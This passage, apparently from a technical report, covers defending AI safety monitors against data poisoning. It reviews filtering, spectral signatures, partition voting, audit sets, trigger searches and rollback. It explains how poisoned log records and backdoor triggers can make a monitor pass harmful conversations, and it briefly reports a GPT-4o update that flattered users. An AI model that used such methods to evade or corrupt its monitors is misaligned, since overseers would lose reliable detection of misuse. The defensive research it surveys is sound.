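An attacker who controls 5% of the data could put every poisoned point at +1 in all 4,096 dimensions. Each coordinate is an ordinary value, and each point is 64 from the centre, about as far as a typical honest point, so a filter that removes distant points would miss them. But they shift the mean by 0.05 in every dimension, for a total error of 0.05 × 64 = 3.2. Taking the median of each dimension separately is worse, with an error of 0.066 in every dimension and 4.2 in total. With 100,000 honest points and no attacker, the mean would be off by only about 0.2.

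The poison does stand out in one way, because it all lies in the same direction. The variance of the data along that direction is about 196, while honest data alone would have a variance of 1. The filtering method that Diakonikolas and Kane describe finds the direction in which the data varies most. If the variance there is larger than honest data could explain, the method removes or down-weights the points furthest out in that direction. It repeats this until no direction looks unusual.

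The stopping rule gives a guarantee because poison cannot move the mean far without adding variance. To shift the mean by δ, a share ε of the points must lie δ/ε away on average, which adds at least

$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{\delta}{\varepsilon}\right)^2=\frac{\delta^2}{\varepsilon}$$

to the variance in that direction. With ε = 5%, a shift of 0.5 requires poison 10 standard deviations out and adds 5 to the variance, which is easy to see. Poison only 3 standard deviations out would be hard to separate from honest data, but it would shift the mean by just 0.15. The filter therefore leaves some poison in place and usually removes some honest points too. If the honest data has a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, the remaining error is at most a constant times σ√ε, whatever the number of dimensions.

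Interaction logs fit these assumptions poorly. The guarantee requires roughly *d*/ε records, where *d* is the number of dimensions. Even ignoring constants, that is about 80,000 in this example, far more than many fine-tuning sets contain. The guarantee also requires that the unpoisoned data not have very large variance in any direction, but real conversations differ enormously by language, subject and format.

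### Cleaning a classifier's training data

Developers often clean data with simpler filters, which discard records that are far from the average or that the model fits badly. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five such filters, each discarding 5% of every class, against attacks designed to get past them. With 3% poison, a spam classifier's error rose from 3% to 24%, and a film review classifier's rose from 12% to 29%. The attacks worked because the poisoned records were coordinated, so that each looked normal enough to pass the filter but together they skewed the classifier.

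These were linear classifiers, which makes the result relevant to activation probes. However, the attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, none of which a chatbot user would know.

In *Sever*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018) adapted filtering to classifier training and tested it against the same family of attacks. SEVER first trains the model normally, then computes each record's gradient, which is the change that training on the record would make to the model's parameters. To do much damage, poisoned records must have large gradients in a shared direction, so SEVER finds the direction in which the gradients vary most, removes the records furthest along it, and trains again.

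On the spam data with 1% poison, the worst attack tested raised SEVER's error to 7.3%. The same amount of poison raised the other filters' error to between 13.4% and 20.5%. With 3% poison, SEVER's error reached 13.5% after two rounds of removal, because some poisoned records could be detected only after others had been removed. A third round reduced the error to at most 7.4% on the six attacks that had caused trouble.

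Both papers measured average error, which a backdoor barely changes, so neither tested filtering against backdoors.

### Spectral signatures of backdoors

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, applied the same idea to backdoors in image classifiers. They trained a network on the poisoned data and took its internal representation of each image. Within each label, they scored images by how far they lay along the direction of greatest variance. They assumed an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, removed 1.5 times that many of the highest-scoring images, and trained a new network on the rest.

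A backdoored network relies heavily on the attacker's feature, so its representations of the poisoned images tend to form a separate group. In one of the harder cases, 250 poisoned images were added to 5,000 clean ones. A filter based on this separation missed 57 of them, but the backdoor's success rate still fell from 74% to 2% after retraining. The method also worked when cats and dogs shared a single label, "pets". A monitor's "harmless" label covers a much wider mixture, including poems, tax questions and code.

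The filter provably works if the average poisoned representation lies far enough from the average clean one:

$$\text{distance}\ \ge\ \sigma\sqrt{\frac{6}{\varepsilon}}$$

Here σ bounds the standard deviation of either group in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share of the records with that label. With 5% poison, the required distance is 11σ. If the same 250 poisoned records are among 500,000, the distance rises to 110σ. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples a backdoor needs hardly grows with the dataset, so collecting more data can leave the attack just as effective and make it harder to detect. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so detection may work at shorter distances.

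Later tests showed this weakness in practice. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on poisoned images that resembled the clean images with the same label. In most cases the filter found none of the 100 poisoned images among 800, even though the researchers had specified which label to search. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, attribute such failures to the defenses' shared assumption that a backdoored model will separate poisoned from clean data without the defender's help. At low poisoning rates the separation is weak, and some attacks deliberately suppress it.

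### Rare misuse can look like poison

The main objection to all these filters is that real misuse, like poison, is rare and unusual. It also comes in groups, because people copy jailbreaks that work. A filter that removes small, distinctive groups may remove the misuse a detector is meant to find. HaloScope has this problem in an extreme form because it depends on hallucinations being outliers.

SEVER's spam tests show how the loss grows when one label is rare. Diakonikolas and colleagues allowed for an attacker who puts all the poison into the smaller class. In each of *r* rounds, they removed this share of each class:

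$$p=\frac{\varepsilon}{r}\cdot\frac{n}{n_{\min}}$$

where *n* is the size of the training set and *n*ₘᵢₙ is the size of the smaller class. The next table applies the rule to a misuse detector, with ε = 1% and two rounds.

| Harmful share of the training set | Removed from each class per round |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1% |
| 20% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 1% | 50% |

A developer can avoid the worst of this by training on a balanced set, as Rapid Response and Sangfor's system do. But balance does not protect examples of a new kind of misuse within the harmful class. Suppose 30 of 3,000 harmful examples use a jailbreak discovered last week. A spectral filter that allows for 1% poison removes the 45 highest-scoring examples, which include all 30 if the new jailbreak is the most distinctive group.

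The filter cannot distinguish the new jailbreak from a backdoor, because each is a few records that share a feature found nowhere else. A person can often tell them apart by checking whether the labels are right. Staff could read the 45 records instead of deleting them, which would take an afternoon at most. This review would not catch poison with correct labels, such as the role-played lies that could weaken a deception detector.

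Another option is to apply automatic filtering only to records labelled "harmless", since poison that hides misuse usually carries that label. The detector would then keep all its harmful examples. It would lose some unusual harmless ones, perhaps from security engineers or speakers of rare languages, and might start raising false alarms about those people.

Filters can also remove much of the clean data without stopping the attack. In a test on spoken commands, *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026) found that the spectral signatures filter removed 70% of the poison and 43% of the clean data. The backdoor still worked 99.5% of the time, and the classifier's accuracy was only 71%.

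One difficulty is that the developer has to guess ε, the contaminated share of the data. Guessing too high discards honest records, and guessing too low leaves poison behind. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) reviews evidence that not knowing ε unavoidably makes the result worse, even in the simple problem of putting a confidence interval around one number.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

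*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits the effect of poison without trying to identify it. The method splits the training data into separate parts using a fixed rule based on each record's content, trains one model on each part, and combines the models' outputs by vote. An added record lands in only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

If 101 models vote 80 to 21 for "harmful", it takes at least 30 added records to change the outcome, because 29 can at worst reduce the vote to 51 to 50. The guarantee holds for any poison, including backdoors, and needs no assumption about what honest data looks like. But it applies to each conversation separately, and close votes have little protection. For example, a result of 55 to 46 is safe against only four added records.

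The guarantee also shrinks if the company reduces false alarms by flagging only conversations that a large majority of the models call harmful. If a flag requires 71 votes, ten poisoned records could be enough to remove the flag from a conversation that would otherwise get 80.

In practice an attacker would need more than the minimum, because one record rarely flips a model. In the simple monitor described earlier, eight poisoned records lowered the predicted probability of harm from 98% to 50%. If each of the 101 models behaved like that one, flipping 30 of them would take about 240 records, placed in the right parts.

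This defense lowers accuracy because each model trains on only a fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi measured accuracy on three image collections. The last column gives the number of training images an attacker could add or remove with at least half the test images provably still classified correctly.

| Images | Models | Accuracy without an attack | Guaranteed for half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|
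| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| Small photos (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Small photos (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Small photos (CIFAR-10) | 1,000 | 44.5% | None |

In tests by Tran and colleagues, an ordinary network classified about 93% of the CIFAR-10 photos correctly. Levine and Feizi lost far less accuracy when they assumed that an attacker could change only labels. They could then learn general image features from all the images, without labels, and train only the final classifiers on separate parts of the data. With 250 models, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.3%, and the predictions for half the test photos could withstand 124 changed labels.

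Activation probes already have this structure, since only the small classifier learns from the labelled records. A vote among 101 linear probes would also take little compute. Cunningham and colleagues give a figure of 377,000 operations per token for one probe, so 101 would take about 38 million, under 0.5% of what their 4-billion-parameter text classifier uses.

The probes' loss of accuracy would depend on the task. Some hallucination probes come close to their best performance with 250 labelled answers, so about 25,000 answers might be enough for 101 of them. Reflection AI's misuse probe was still improving at nearly a million labelled passages, so splitting its data would probably make it less accurate. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that this dependence is fundamental. If the conjecture is true, voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection,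 as long as the individual models learn from as little data as possible.

The guarantee fails if one record can affect several models, and a company could let this happen without noticing. It would happen if the company also trained the main model on the same chats, set a shared threshold from the logs, or had one self-trained detector label everything. It would also happen if a language model expanded one reported jailbreak into 1,000 variants that ended up in different parts. The company could fix this last problem by putting all of an account's records, and everything generated from them, in the same part. The guarantee would then cover a certain number of poisoned accounts instead of records, but 30 verified US accounts cost about $8 at the prices given earlier.

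Voting can also keep a monitor from learning about rare misuse. If no 29 added records can change a verdict, then 29 genuine reports of a new jailbreak cannot change it either. A company could avoid this by training every model on the examples staff have checked and dividing only the unchecked ones among the models. The guarantee would still hold for the unchecked records. Nobody appears to have tried this on a monitor.

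### When most of the data is untrusted

The methods described so far work only if most records are honest, which may not be true for a narrow subject. In the earlier example of a technical topic with 500 honest conversations and 500 from an attacker, statistics alone cannot show which half is honest.

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) describes an algorithm that returns a short list of answers, at least one of which is close to correct. It works because untrusted records either resemble the honest ones, and so cannot bias the answer much, or differ from them enough to form a separate cluster. A small set of verified records can then be used to choose the right answer from the list. The number of verified records needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, so a list of 100 answers requires about twice as many as a list of 10.

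For a monitor, this could mean training a few candidate probes on a disputed subject and choosing among them with a handful of fresh conversations labeled by staff. This would not expose a backdoor if the labeled conversations lacked the attacker's feature, because a clean probe and a poisoned one would then classify them all the same way.

Qi and colleagues use trusted data in another way that doesn't require it to contain the hidden feature. They give a small clean set random labels and train a model on it together with the suspect data, giving the random labels much more weight. This prevents the model from learning the normal link between content and label. It can still learn the link between the hidden feature and the attacker's label, because the feature is absent from the clean set. Records whose given labels the model still predicts are therefore probably poisoned. The method beat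 14 other defences across 14 attacks on image and malware classifiers, but they did not test it on text.

### Which guarantees survive fine-tuning

Training a linear probe in the standard way is a convex problem, so it cannot get stuck in a solution worse than the best one. Fine-tuning a language model is not convex, and most of the guarantees weaken or disappear.

| Method | Linear probe on fixed activations | Fine-tuned text classifier |
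|---|---|---|
| Median or filtered mean | Covers averages, such as the centre of a class, but not the trained probe | Same |
| SEVER | Close to the best average loss, if honest data is well behaved | Only that training stops near a point where it could also have stopped on clean data, which may be a poor one |
| Spectral signatures | Removes poison that lies far enough from clean data | Same, but nothing ensures that it lies far enough |
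| Voting | Holds for each input, cheaply | Holds for each input if training is exactly repeatable, at high cost |
| Charikar and colleagues' list | Holds for convex training | None |

Spectral signatures may work less well for probes than for text classifiers. Tran and colleagues found that the method failed on raw images and needed a network whose training had amplified the attacker's feature. Training a probe doesn't change the watched model's activations, so it doesn't amplify the feature in them.

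Voting is the only one of these methods whose guarantee fully covers a fine-tuned classifier, but a company would have to fine-tune and run many copies. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) obtains stronger guarantees from fewer models by analysing how each one responds to changed labels. So far, the analysis is exact only for very wide networks and does not cover added records.

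### Tests on language models

No published test appears to have applied these defences to a poisoned safety monitor. On other language models, voting has done best. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) extended voting to models that write text. They cut the success rate of backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%. They could also guarantee that an agent would not make certain harmful tool calls when an attacker had altered up to 0.5% of the training data. Voting requires running many models, which made responses slow. Fine-tuning only part of each model reduced the delay but weakened the guarantees.

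Filters have done worse. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples, meant to make a model leak its training data, with 5,040 ordinary maths examples. It tested three anomaly detectors for text and a language model that judged each example's quality. Most of the set-ups found no poison, and the best one missed more than half. *SafeTune* (2026) filtered the training data of two models that write code for chip designs, but the backdoor's success rate fell only from 94% to 91% in one and from 96% to 94% in the other.

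A filter can also look effective when nobody has measured what it removed. *From Theory to Practice* (2025) applied spectral signatures to 50,285 social media posts used as examples in a language model's prompt. The filter flagged 873 posts (1.7%), and the paper cites this as evidence that it isolated the poisoned ones. But the researchers had set the filter to flag the top 2%, so it would have flagged about as many in clean data.

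Draganov and colleagues report the most pessimistic result. Their poison gave chat models a hidden bias in favour of a chosen subject, and it survived 11 defences, including spectral signatures and a language model that had been told exactly how the attack worked. However, every example in their main datasets was poisoned. In Huber's model that is ε = 100%, where no robust method could succeed, so the result is stronger evidence against judging examples by their content than against robust statistics. A chatbot user could hardly supply a whole training set, though a dishonest data vendor might. Draganov and colleagues recommend auditing the trained model as well as its data, and their audits sometimes detected the attack after every filter had failed.

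## What can a held-out audit set catch, and what does it miss?

Filters and robust training methods can fail without visible signs, but a company can still test the finished monitor on an audit set, labelled examples that it uses only for testing. The test measures the monitor's mistakes, so it doesn't depend on how the poison got in. But it reveals only the mistakes that the monitor makes on those examples.

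### Why a random slice of the logs is not independent

Developers usually test a classifier on a random part of the dataset that they set aside before training. If the dataset comes from user logs, the attacker's records end up in both the training and test sets, with the same wrong labels. Suppose that 2% of the records are harmful conversations labelled "harmless", and that the developer sets 1,000 records aside. About 20 of these will be the attacker's. A sound monitor that flags them will be scored as having raised 20 false alarms, while a poisoned monitor that passes them will be scored as correct on all 20, so the developer would conclude that the poisoned monitor is better.

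If people relabelled the 1,000 records, this error would disappear. A relabelled slice is useful because it may contain the feature that activates a backdoor, but the attacker would still influence which conversations it contains. Copies of a popular prompt can also end up in both the training set and the audit set, making the monitor look better on new text than it is.

Public benchmarks have a similar weakness, since developers may have trained on them. One detector tested in *GuardNet* (2026) had a perfect score on a test set that overlapped with public data, but correctly flagged none of the attacks in a collection that was new to it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten publicly available monitors. The most accurate one was right on 91.0% of prompts from public collections but 33.8% of 145 newly written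 ones. Nearly all the new prompts were harmful, and many were disguised as business or research tasks, so they were probably harder as well as unfamiliar. Still, another monitor's accuracy was only 6.5 percentage points lower on the new prompts.

### Building a set that poison cannot reach

Audit examples should come from people the company can identify, such as staff, hired red-teamers, and customers who agree by contract to share real conversations. Nobody should type them into an ordinary chatbot account, because they would then enter the logs and might end up in the training data.

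People should also assign the labels. Two people can label each example separately, and a third can settle disagreements. Young reports agreement of 0.89 on the labels for the 145 new prompts, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Deception is harder to label from a transcript, so an audit set for a deception detector needs scripted situations in which the company already knows what the model was told and what it did.

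The team that trains the monitor should not see the examples in the audit set. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) tells developers to protect test data against unauthorised access and recommends independent security testers. In TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, contractors built software to detect backdoors in AI models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the contractors sent their software to NIST, which ran it on hidden test models, on machines cut off from the internet, and sent back the results. Most rounds also had a holdout set separate from the test set. A company could test a monitor the same way, with the training team handing over each new version and a separate audit team returning the scores.

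Even honest staff can make an audit set unreliable by using it too often. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a monitor, each of which misses 10% of harmful conversations, and tests them all on the same 300 harmful examples. If their errors are independent, the best-scoring version will appear to miss only about 7%. If the team picks this version and reports its score, it will overstate the monitor's quality, even though nobody trained on the examples. The audit team can prevent this by testing only versions that the company intends to deploy. For the same reason, a small trusted set used in training a monitor or choosing between candidates cannot also serve as the audit set.

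The set also has to keep up with what users and attackers send. The audit team can add a dated batch every month or quarter and leave the old batches unchanged, so that it can compare versions of the monitor on identical examples. When the monitor fails on some of them, the training team will want those examples to fix the problem. It is better to tell the training team only what kind of example failed and let it collect its own. The audit team has to remove any example that goes into training and write a replacement.

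### Small groups disappear in the overall rate

Suppose that a monitor flags 1% of harmless traffic. After an update, it flags everything from a group that makes up 0.2% of that traffic, such as people who write in a particular language. This is the kind of narrow false alarm that *Rapid Poison* produced. The new overall rate is

$$0.998\times 1\%+0.002\times 100\%\approx 1.2\%$$

In an audit of 5,000 harmless items, the company would expect about 60 flags instead of 50. A sound monitor would produce 60 or more by chance in about 9% of such audits, so the total alone would not be strong evidence of a problem. But the 5,000 items include about ten from the affected group, and the monitor flags all ten. A sound monitor would flag one of those ten in about a tenth of audits, and practically never all ten.

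The company can see this only if it has recorded which group each item belongs to. It should also choose the number of items from each group in advance, because a random sample of 5,000 would contain, on average, only one item from a group that makes up 0.02% of traffic. It can then get the overall rate by weighting each group's result by the group's share of traffic.

When an audit checks many groups, some may look bad by chance. With ten harmless items in each of 100 groups, a sound monitor with a 1% false positive rate has about a 35% chance of flagging two or more items in at least one group. If the audit team investigates only groups with three or more flags, that chance falls to about 1%. But ten items are too few to reliably reveal a milder fault. If poison raised one group's false positive rate from 1% to 10%, three or more of its ten items would be flagged in only 7% of audits. With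 100 items per group and a threshold of six flags, the audit would catch the change 94% of the time and raise a false alarm about some group in roughly 5% of audits. That would take 10,000 harmless items, in addition to the harmful items the company needs.

A lower false positive rate makes the same fault easier to see. If the monitor normally flags 0.05% of harmless traffic, as Anthropic's did in its live trial, the company expects 2.5 flags in 5,000 harmless items. If the monitor starts flagging everything from the group that makes up 0.2% of those items, the expected number rises to 12.5, which is a noticeable increase even in the total.

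Groups also overlap. An audit set that covers 20 subjects, ten languages and five formats has 1,000 possible combinations. With one example of each, the set has 50 examples per subject, 100 per language and 200 per format. It could reveal a fault that affects all legal questions, but a fault limited to legal questions written in Portuguese in one format would show up as a single error. No affordable audit set covers every combination well, so the company has to decide which ones matter, perhaps starting with those its largest customers use.

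### What a clean result means

Suppose the monitor catches all 300 harmful examples of some kind in the audit set. Its true miss rate could still be above zero. If the miss rate is *p*, the chance of no misses in 300 independent trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the company can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most about 1%. In general, if there are no misses in *n* trials, the 95% upper limit is about 3/*n*.

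| True miss rate | Examples needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The limit applies only to harmful conversations like those the company tested. Testing on 300 English requests for malware provides no assurance about requests in Korean or requests about biological weapons.

The trials also have to be independent. If a language model wrote the 300 examples as variants of ten jailbreaks, the monitor may well catch either all the variants of a given jailbreak or none of them. The test then has closer to ten trials than 300, and catching all ten is consistent with a miss rate of up to 26%. A company that expands its audit set with generated variants should count only the original examples when it calculates this limit.

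### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

An audit set can expose a backdoor only if its examples contain the attacker's feature. If the feature occurs in one in a million ordinary conversations, a random audit set of 5,000 has a 0.5% chance of containing it. An attacker can reduce that chance to zero by choosing a feature that never occurs in ordinary conversations. The feature would also have to appear in a harmful example, because the monitor is right to pass a harmless one.

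The calculation for a clean result does not apply to backdoors because it assumes that the audit examples resemble the attacks the monitor will face. The attacker's future messages will contain a trigger that the auditors have never seen.

An audit can do better when the feature is ordinary, such as a file format, a language or a product's name. The audit team can rewrite each harmful example in every format and language that the monitor should handle. If the monitor catches a request in plain text but passes the same request as a table, the team has found a fault, whether or not an attacker caused it. TrojAI found that models trained on clean data can pick up accidental shortcuts that behave much like planted backdoors. Reese and colleagues report that these shortcuts were a persistent source of false positives. Either kind of fault is a reason for the company not to deploy the monitor,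 but only a planted one calls for a search for the attacker.

Examining the training data can also catch poisoning that questioning the trained model misses. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found in small tests that a language model reading training samples picked out poisoned ones, although black-box audits of the trained model mostly missed the resulting behaviour.

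### Searching for the hidden feature

A defender can instead try many possible features and see which ones change the monitor's answers. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models to test such searches. Some acted as safety monitors that had learned to call a harmful prompt "safe" when a planted feature was present. The defender had the model's weights and knew which misbehaviour to look for, but had no training data and no clean copy of the model to compare it with.

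The simplest method did best. It adds each of about 24,000 tokens in turn to about 150 test prompts and ranks the tokens by how often they produce the bad behaviour. The planted token came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Three methods that use the model's gradients to construct a suspicious text never found the planted token and produced generic jailbreaks instead.

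These results are less encouraging than they look, because the researchers had put the planted token on the list. A real defender can test every token individually, but not every phrase. With 24,000 tokens and 150 prompts, testing every token takes 3.6 million classifications, and testing every pair takes about 86 billion. Some backdoors in the collection were triggered by the subject of the conversation rather than by fixed wording, so a search through tokens cannot find them.

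Backdoors sometimes respond to more inputs than the attacker intended, which makes them easier to find. The researchers tied one backdoor to a set of phrases referring to one politician, but it also responded to the names of other politicians in up to 97% of tests.

The search also finds weaknesses that nobody planted. In one of the safety monitors, 97% of random tokens turned the answer from "unsafe" to "safe", so ranking first on the list did not distinguish the planted token from an ordinary one. In another, 22 candidates ranked above the planted token. Hughes and colleagues could remove most such false hits by measuring how strongly each candidate suppressed the link between the model's weights and its normal behaviour. They describe this measure for refusals and for positive or negative tone, but not for the safety monitors. In the worst cases, a company would have little need to tell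 planted weaknesses from unplanted ones, since it should not deploy a monitor that almost any extra word can defeat.

A company that checks its own monitor has access to the training data, which the defender in *ToxScreen* does not. It could list the words and phrases that are common in newly added "harmless" records but rare in older ones, add each to known harmful examples, and look for any that make the monitor pass those examples. Any fixed phrase the attacker used would be in the new records. The *ToxScreen* results do not show how well this check would work.

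### What theory says about undetectable backdoors

Some backdoors cannot be found by any practical amount of testing. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this using digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but which a program can check. A dishonest developer adds a hidden check to a classifier, so that an input containing a valid signature gets whatever answer the developer wants. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which this classifier differs from the honest version, and cryptographers believe such forgery is infeasible. For one way of training classifiers, the paper also proves, under another standard cryptographic assumption, that a backdoor can stay hidden from someone who has all the weights and the training data.

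In both constructions, the attacker trains the classifier or alters it directly. A chatbot user who adds records to a log can do neither. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that poisoned data would probably not produce an undetectable backdoor. The proofs matter more to a company that buys a monitor from a supplier it does not trust, or that has a dishonest employee on its training team.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a stronger reason to think that user poisoning is different. If a backdoor enters a model only through the labels of poisoned examples, then ordinary training learned the hidden rule from those examples. A defender with the model's weights and equally many labelled examples, some with the feature and some without, can learn the rule by running the same training. An attacker therefore can't use poisoned labels to install a rule that is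 too complicated for such a defender to learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using a simple secret rule and a very complicated one. With 10,000 triggering examples, the models learned the simple rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and a defender trained on a similar sample reached 85% to 93%. With the complicated rule, both stayed near chance, at about 50%, so the backdoor did not work.

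However, the defender needs examples that contain the hidden feature. An audit set will seldom have any, but an incident may supply them. If investigators find conversations that the monitor wrongly passed, or trace the poisoned records, they can use these to train a detector for the hidden rule. They can then search old logs for other uses of the backdoor, so there is good reason to keep the conversations that a monitor passed as well as those it flagged. The proof does not cover an attacker who tunes the training texts so that they differ from the messages sent later, although Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has gained cryptographic secrecy this way.

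A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves this for tasks whose correct answers have certain mathematical regularities. The distinction between "harmful" and "harmless" probably lacks them. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) offers practical evidence from image classifiers. Backdoors made with little poison were hard to detect, but retraining on a small trusted set removed them. Backdoors made with more poison survived retraining better but were easier to detect. The trusted set was 1% or 2.5% as large as the training data, depending on the image collection, and retraining reduced accuracy by at most two percentage points.

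### Running the old and new monitors side by side

An audit set contains thousands of examples, while a large chatbot has millions of conversations. Before a new monitor replaces the old one, a company can run both on live traffic and let only the old one act, which engineers call shadow deployment. Cunningham and colleagues ran their month-long live trial this way.

Staff can then read the conversations on which the two monitors disagree. Poison that hides misuse would show up among those that only the old monitor flagged, and new false alarms would show up among those that only the new one flagged. This is a much better use of reviewers' time than reading a random sample, which would consist almost entirely of harmless conversations that both monitors pass. Sorting the disagreements by subject, language and format shows whether they cluster in one group.

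Comparing two monitors on the same items also makes small changes easier to detect. Young used a standard method for this, McNemar's test, which ignores every item on which the monitors are both right or both wrong. If *b* items are wrong only in the new monitor and *c* only in the old one, the test computes

$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

If the monitors were equally good, a value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Suppose that in the audit of 5,000 items, the new monitor makes the same 50 errors as the old one plus 10 more on the affected group. Then *b* is 10, *c* is 0, and the result is 10, which is clear evidence of a change. The totals of 50 and 60 errors could not provide that evidence. But retraining usually changes other answers too. If the new monitor also makes 20 new errors elsewhere and corrects 20 old ones, *b* is 30, *c* is 20, and the result is only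 2. The audit team would again have to look at the groups separately.

Comparing each new monitor with the previous version works poorly against the slow attacks described earlier. If poison raises the miss rate on one subject by one percentage point a week, an audit with 300 harmful examples on that subject will find only three more misses than the week before, but after 20 weeks it will find 60 more than at the start. The company should also compare each new monitor with a fixed older version, preferably one trained without any user logs. If both monitors learned from the same poisoned records, they will make the same mistakes, and the comparison will not reveal them. The comparison will also miss a backdoor that the attacker has not yet used.

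### Rolling back

A faulty update can pass its tests if none of them measures the fault. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged impulsive or angry behaviour. This was a chat model, not a monitor, and nobody had attacked it, but its training had included a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for flattery and released it anyway. It finished the release on a Friday and began a full rollback the following Monday, which took about 24 hours.

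The UK government's code recommends that operators be able to restore a "known good state". For a monitor, this means keeping the old version, its threshold, and a record of its training data. An old activation probe may no longer work if the chat model has changed since, so the company has to keep a probe for each chat model in use.

Rolling back to the previous version may not remove a backdoor, since it may have entered several updates earlier and gone undetected in every audit since. The company may have to return to a version from before the poisoning.

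An old monitor will also miss the newest jailbreaks. If the new monitor misses misuse, the company can run both and act when either one flags a conversation. With false positive rates of 0.05% each, the two together flag at most 0.1% of harmless traffic, and an attacker who has a backdoor in the new monitor still has to get past the old one. If the new monitor raises false alarms, adding a second monitor cannot remove them. Until it has retrained, the company has to either use the old monitor and miss the newest jailbreaks or use the new one and accept its false alarms.
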